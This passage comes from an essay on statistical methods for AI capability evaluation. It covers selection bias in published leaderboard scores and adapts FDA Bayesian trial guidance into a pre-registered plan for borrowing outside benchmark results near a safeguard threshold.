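Everything above assumes that the lab would have seen the outside result whatever the score. If people publish good results and keep poor ones private, the published scores are too high on average. Discounting reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, as with bias from a harness. If selection has added 4 points to the outside score, the lab's final estimate at a0 = 0.2 is still about 1.3 points too high, and the interval doesn't widen to account for the error.

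The best-documented case is from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the leaderboard had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The listed version was not guaranteed to be the one available to customers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor on the same leaderboard, but the team measured the advantage using about two million votes and its own private tests. The researchers want the leaderboard to publish every submitted score permanently and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time.

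Selection inflates a score less when the hidden versions are more similar. The outside result in the running example has a standard error of about 2 points. If its publisher had picked the best of 27 equally good versions with independent errors, the score would be about 4 points too high on average. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured the correlation between the scores of related models. For one family, it was 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the random sample and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects as the random sample. The expected inflation would be about 3 points with a correlation of 0.46 and 1 point with a correlation of 0.92.

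Nobody outside a company knows how many versions of a model it tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many it could have tried before its claim lost statistical support. They examined 394 pairs of models ranked next to each other on a large public leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant even if its developer had tried only one version. In one of the other three, the claim to third place, the lead was no longer significant if the developer had tried three or more versions. A lab can apply the same idea to a threshold of 65%. The outside score of 70% is significantly above that threshold at the 5% level if it was the only attempt, but not if it was the best of more than about five independent attempts.

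Developers can report selected results without being dishonest. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that most of the models they studied had official scores above the median score across reasonable prompts, and point out that a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development. Other cases look deliberate. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told an interviewer that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

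Developers also choose which benchmarks to report, as *GardenBench* (2026) notes, and can leave out the ones where a model did badly. Public databases may then pass this bias on. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) warns that developers' scores may be optimistic compared with independent ones, yet its own database uses the developer's figure when sources disagree, because the goal is broad coverage rather than exact scores.

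Some evidence suggests that the effect on overall rankings is small. Ho and colleagues made two sets of estimates of models' capabilities, one from benchmarks that developers probably optimize for and one from other benchmarks. The first set was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. They compared averages across many benchmarks, so the result doesn't rule out a large bias in one published score.

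The direction of the bias depends on who publishes. A company may prefer high scores for its own model and low ones for its rivals'. In Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's tests, giving one model its best prompt and the others their defaults moved it from fifth place to third. So if the outside result comes from a competitor's comparison table, the lab should suspect that it is too low. An evaluator that publishes results for every model it tests, under settings fixed in advance, gives the lab the least reason to suspect bias in either direction.

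### What drug regulators ask for

Medicine has rules for these choices because a drug company that picks its own prior can make a weak drug look effective. In the FDA's draft guidance of January 2026, a trial succeeds if Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. The lab's rule has the same form, but d is the target score, a is 65% and c is 10%.

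The guidance allows three ways to choose these values. A company can set them to keep type I error at a fixed level, which suits trials that borrow nothing. It can judge directly whether the remaining chance of error is small enough, if the prior accurately reflects the outside evidence. Or it can minimize the expected loss from wrong decisions, which gives the 1/(1 + C) rule.

In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, a March 2026 commentary, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek write that the FDA no longer insists on controlling type I error when a prior contains real information, which they call a major break with the past. They support the change but worry that companies will use favourable priors to bring in optimistic assumptions. To guard against this, they recommend that companies state the prior clearly, show reviewers how much it affects the result, and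 agree on the success criteria beforehand.

The FDA also tries to prevent companies from choosing only sources that favour them. A company should decide what kinds of study to include before it searches for them, consider evidence that points the other way, and explain how it avoided using only the most favourable results. In some cases, the agency sees an advantage in fixing the borrowing method before anyone has seen the results to be borrowed. A developer close to a dangerous-capability threshold could follow the same rules, but it would need to guard against estimates that are too low, because it gains from a low estimate where a drug company gains from a high one.

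If the company has good evidence of a bias, the guidance lets it include the bias in the model, which is the right way to handle selective publication. The guidance also warns against priors so strong that the new trial hardly matters. Without a discount, an adult trial's results could be enough to approve a drug for children whatever the children's trial found. Similarly, in the running example with C = 9, full pooling would lead the lab to add safeguards even if its model solved only 89 of the 200 tasks.

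The agency recommends against using the rise in type I error to measure how much a prior borrows. That error rate is calculated on the assumption that the drug has no effect, while an informative prior is usually based on the assumption that it has one. Calderazzo and colleagues accept that the maximum error rate would not matter if the prior were certain to be right, but they want protection in case it is wrong. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues show why this protection is needed, since with a fixed discount of 0.5 the type I error rate approaches 100% as the outside average rises.

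Calderazzo and colleagues therefore propose two limits on the type I error rate. The upper limit restricts false positives, and the lower limit restricts the loss of power when the outside data point the other way. In their simulations, the error rate of a test with a nominal rate of 2.5% could range from 1% to 7.5%. A second version also returns gradually to the ordinary test as the conflict between the two sets of data grows. They think the company and the regulator should agree on the limits, since they can't be derived from a formula.

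A lab can openly treat high and low published scores differently by setting the two limits at different distances from the ordinary test. With C = 9 and no borrowing, the lab adds safeguards if the model solves at least 122 tasks. It could rule that no outside result may lower this threshold below 118, so that a model with a true score of 60% gets needless safeguards at most 64% of the time. It could also rule that no outside result may raise the threshold above 122, so that a low published score never removes safeguards the lab would have added based on its internal run alone.

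### A written borrowing plan

The FDA lists what a company should document before a trial that borrows outside data. The table adapts that list by analogy to the running benchmark example and adds the two limits. The values are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision rule | Add safeguards if the probability of a target score above 65% is more than 10%, because a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm |
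| Sources | Every published score for this model on either version up to a stated date, with reasons for each exclusion |
| Relevance | Version, harness, settings and grader for each source, and whether task-level results are available |
| Selection | Whether the publisher reports every run, and the correction if it does not |
| Discount | A typical gap of 8 points from all causes, so the 500 outside tasks count as 31 |
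| Influence | The outside score of 70% lowers the cut-off from 122 solved tasks to 120 |
| Limits | No outside result may move the cut-off below 118 or above 122 |
| Conflict | If a paired test on the anchor tasks finds a difference, run the model in the evaluator's harness before deciding |
| Error rates | Chances of needless and missed safeguards for true scores from 55% to 75%, including cases where the outside score is 10 points too high or too low |
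| Other assumptions | Results with no borrowing, with full pooling and with several discounts in between |

With 120 solved tasks, the lab would just reach the cut-off. The paired test in the running example also shows a difference, so under the plan the lab would use the evaluator's harness before making a final decision.

Some of this already has a counterpart in AI evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, lists selective testing and disclosure among the problems with current reports. A lab could adapt its checklist for the entry on relevance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* uses that standard and also recommends that developers publish in advance examples of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk.

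According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the drug industry group PhRMA objected that the draft's paperwork demands could discourage some Bayesian methods, including priors that carry almost no outside information and so need little justification. A lab that borrows no outside results could likewise leave out most of the table, though it would still need to include the decision rule and the error rates.

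The developer could give an outside assessor a dated copy of its plan before testing any checkpoint of the model on the benchmark. The assessor could then report any later change to the discount or the list of sources, and whether the developer had already seen the model's score when it made the change. A plan kept only in the developer's files would prove little, because the developer could write several and show the one that fits its results.
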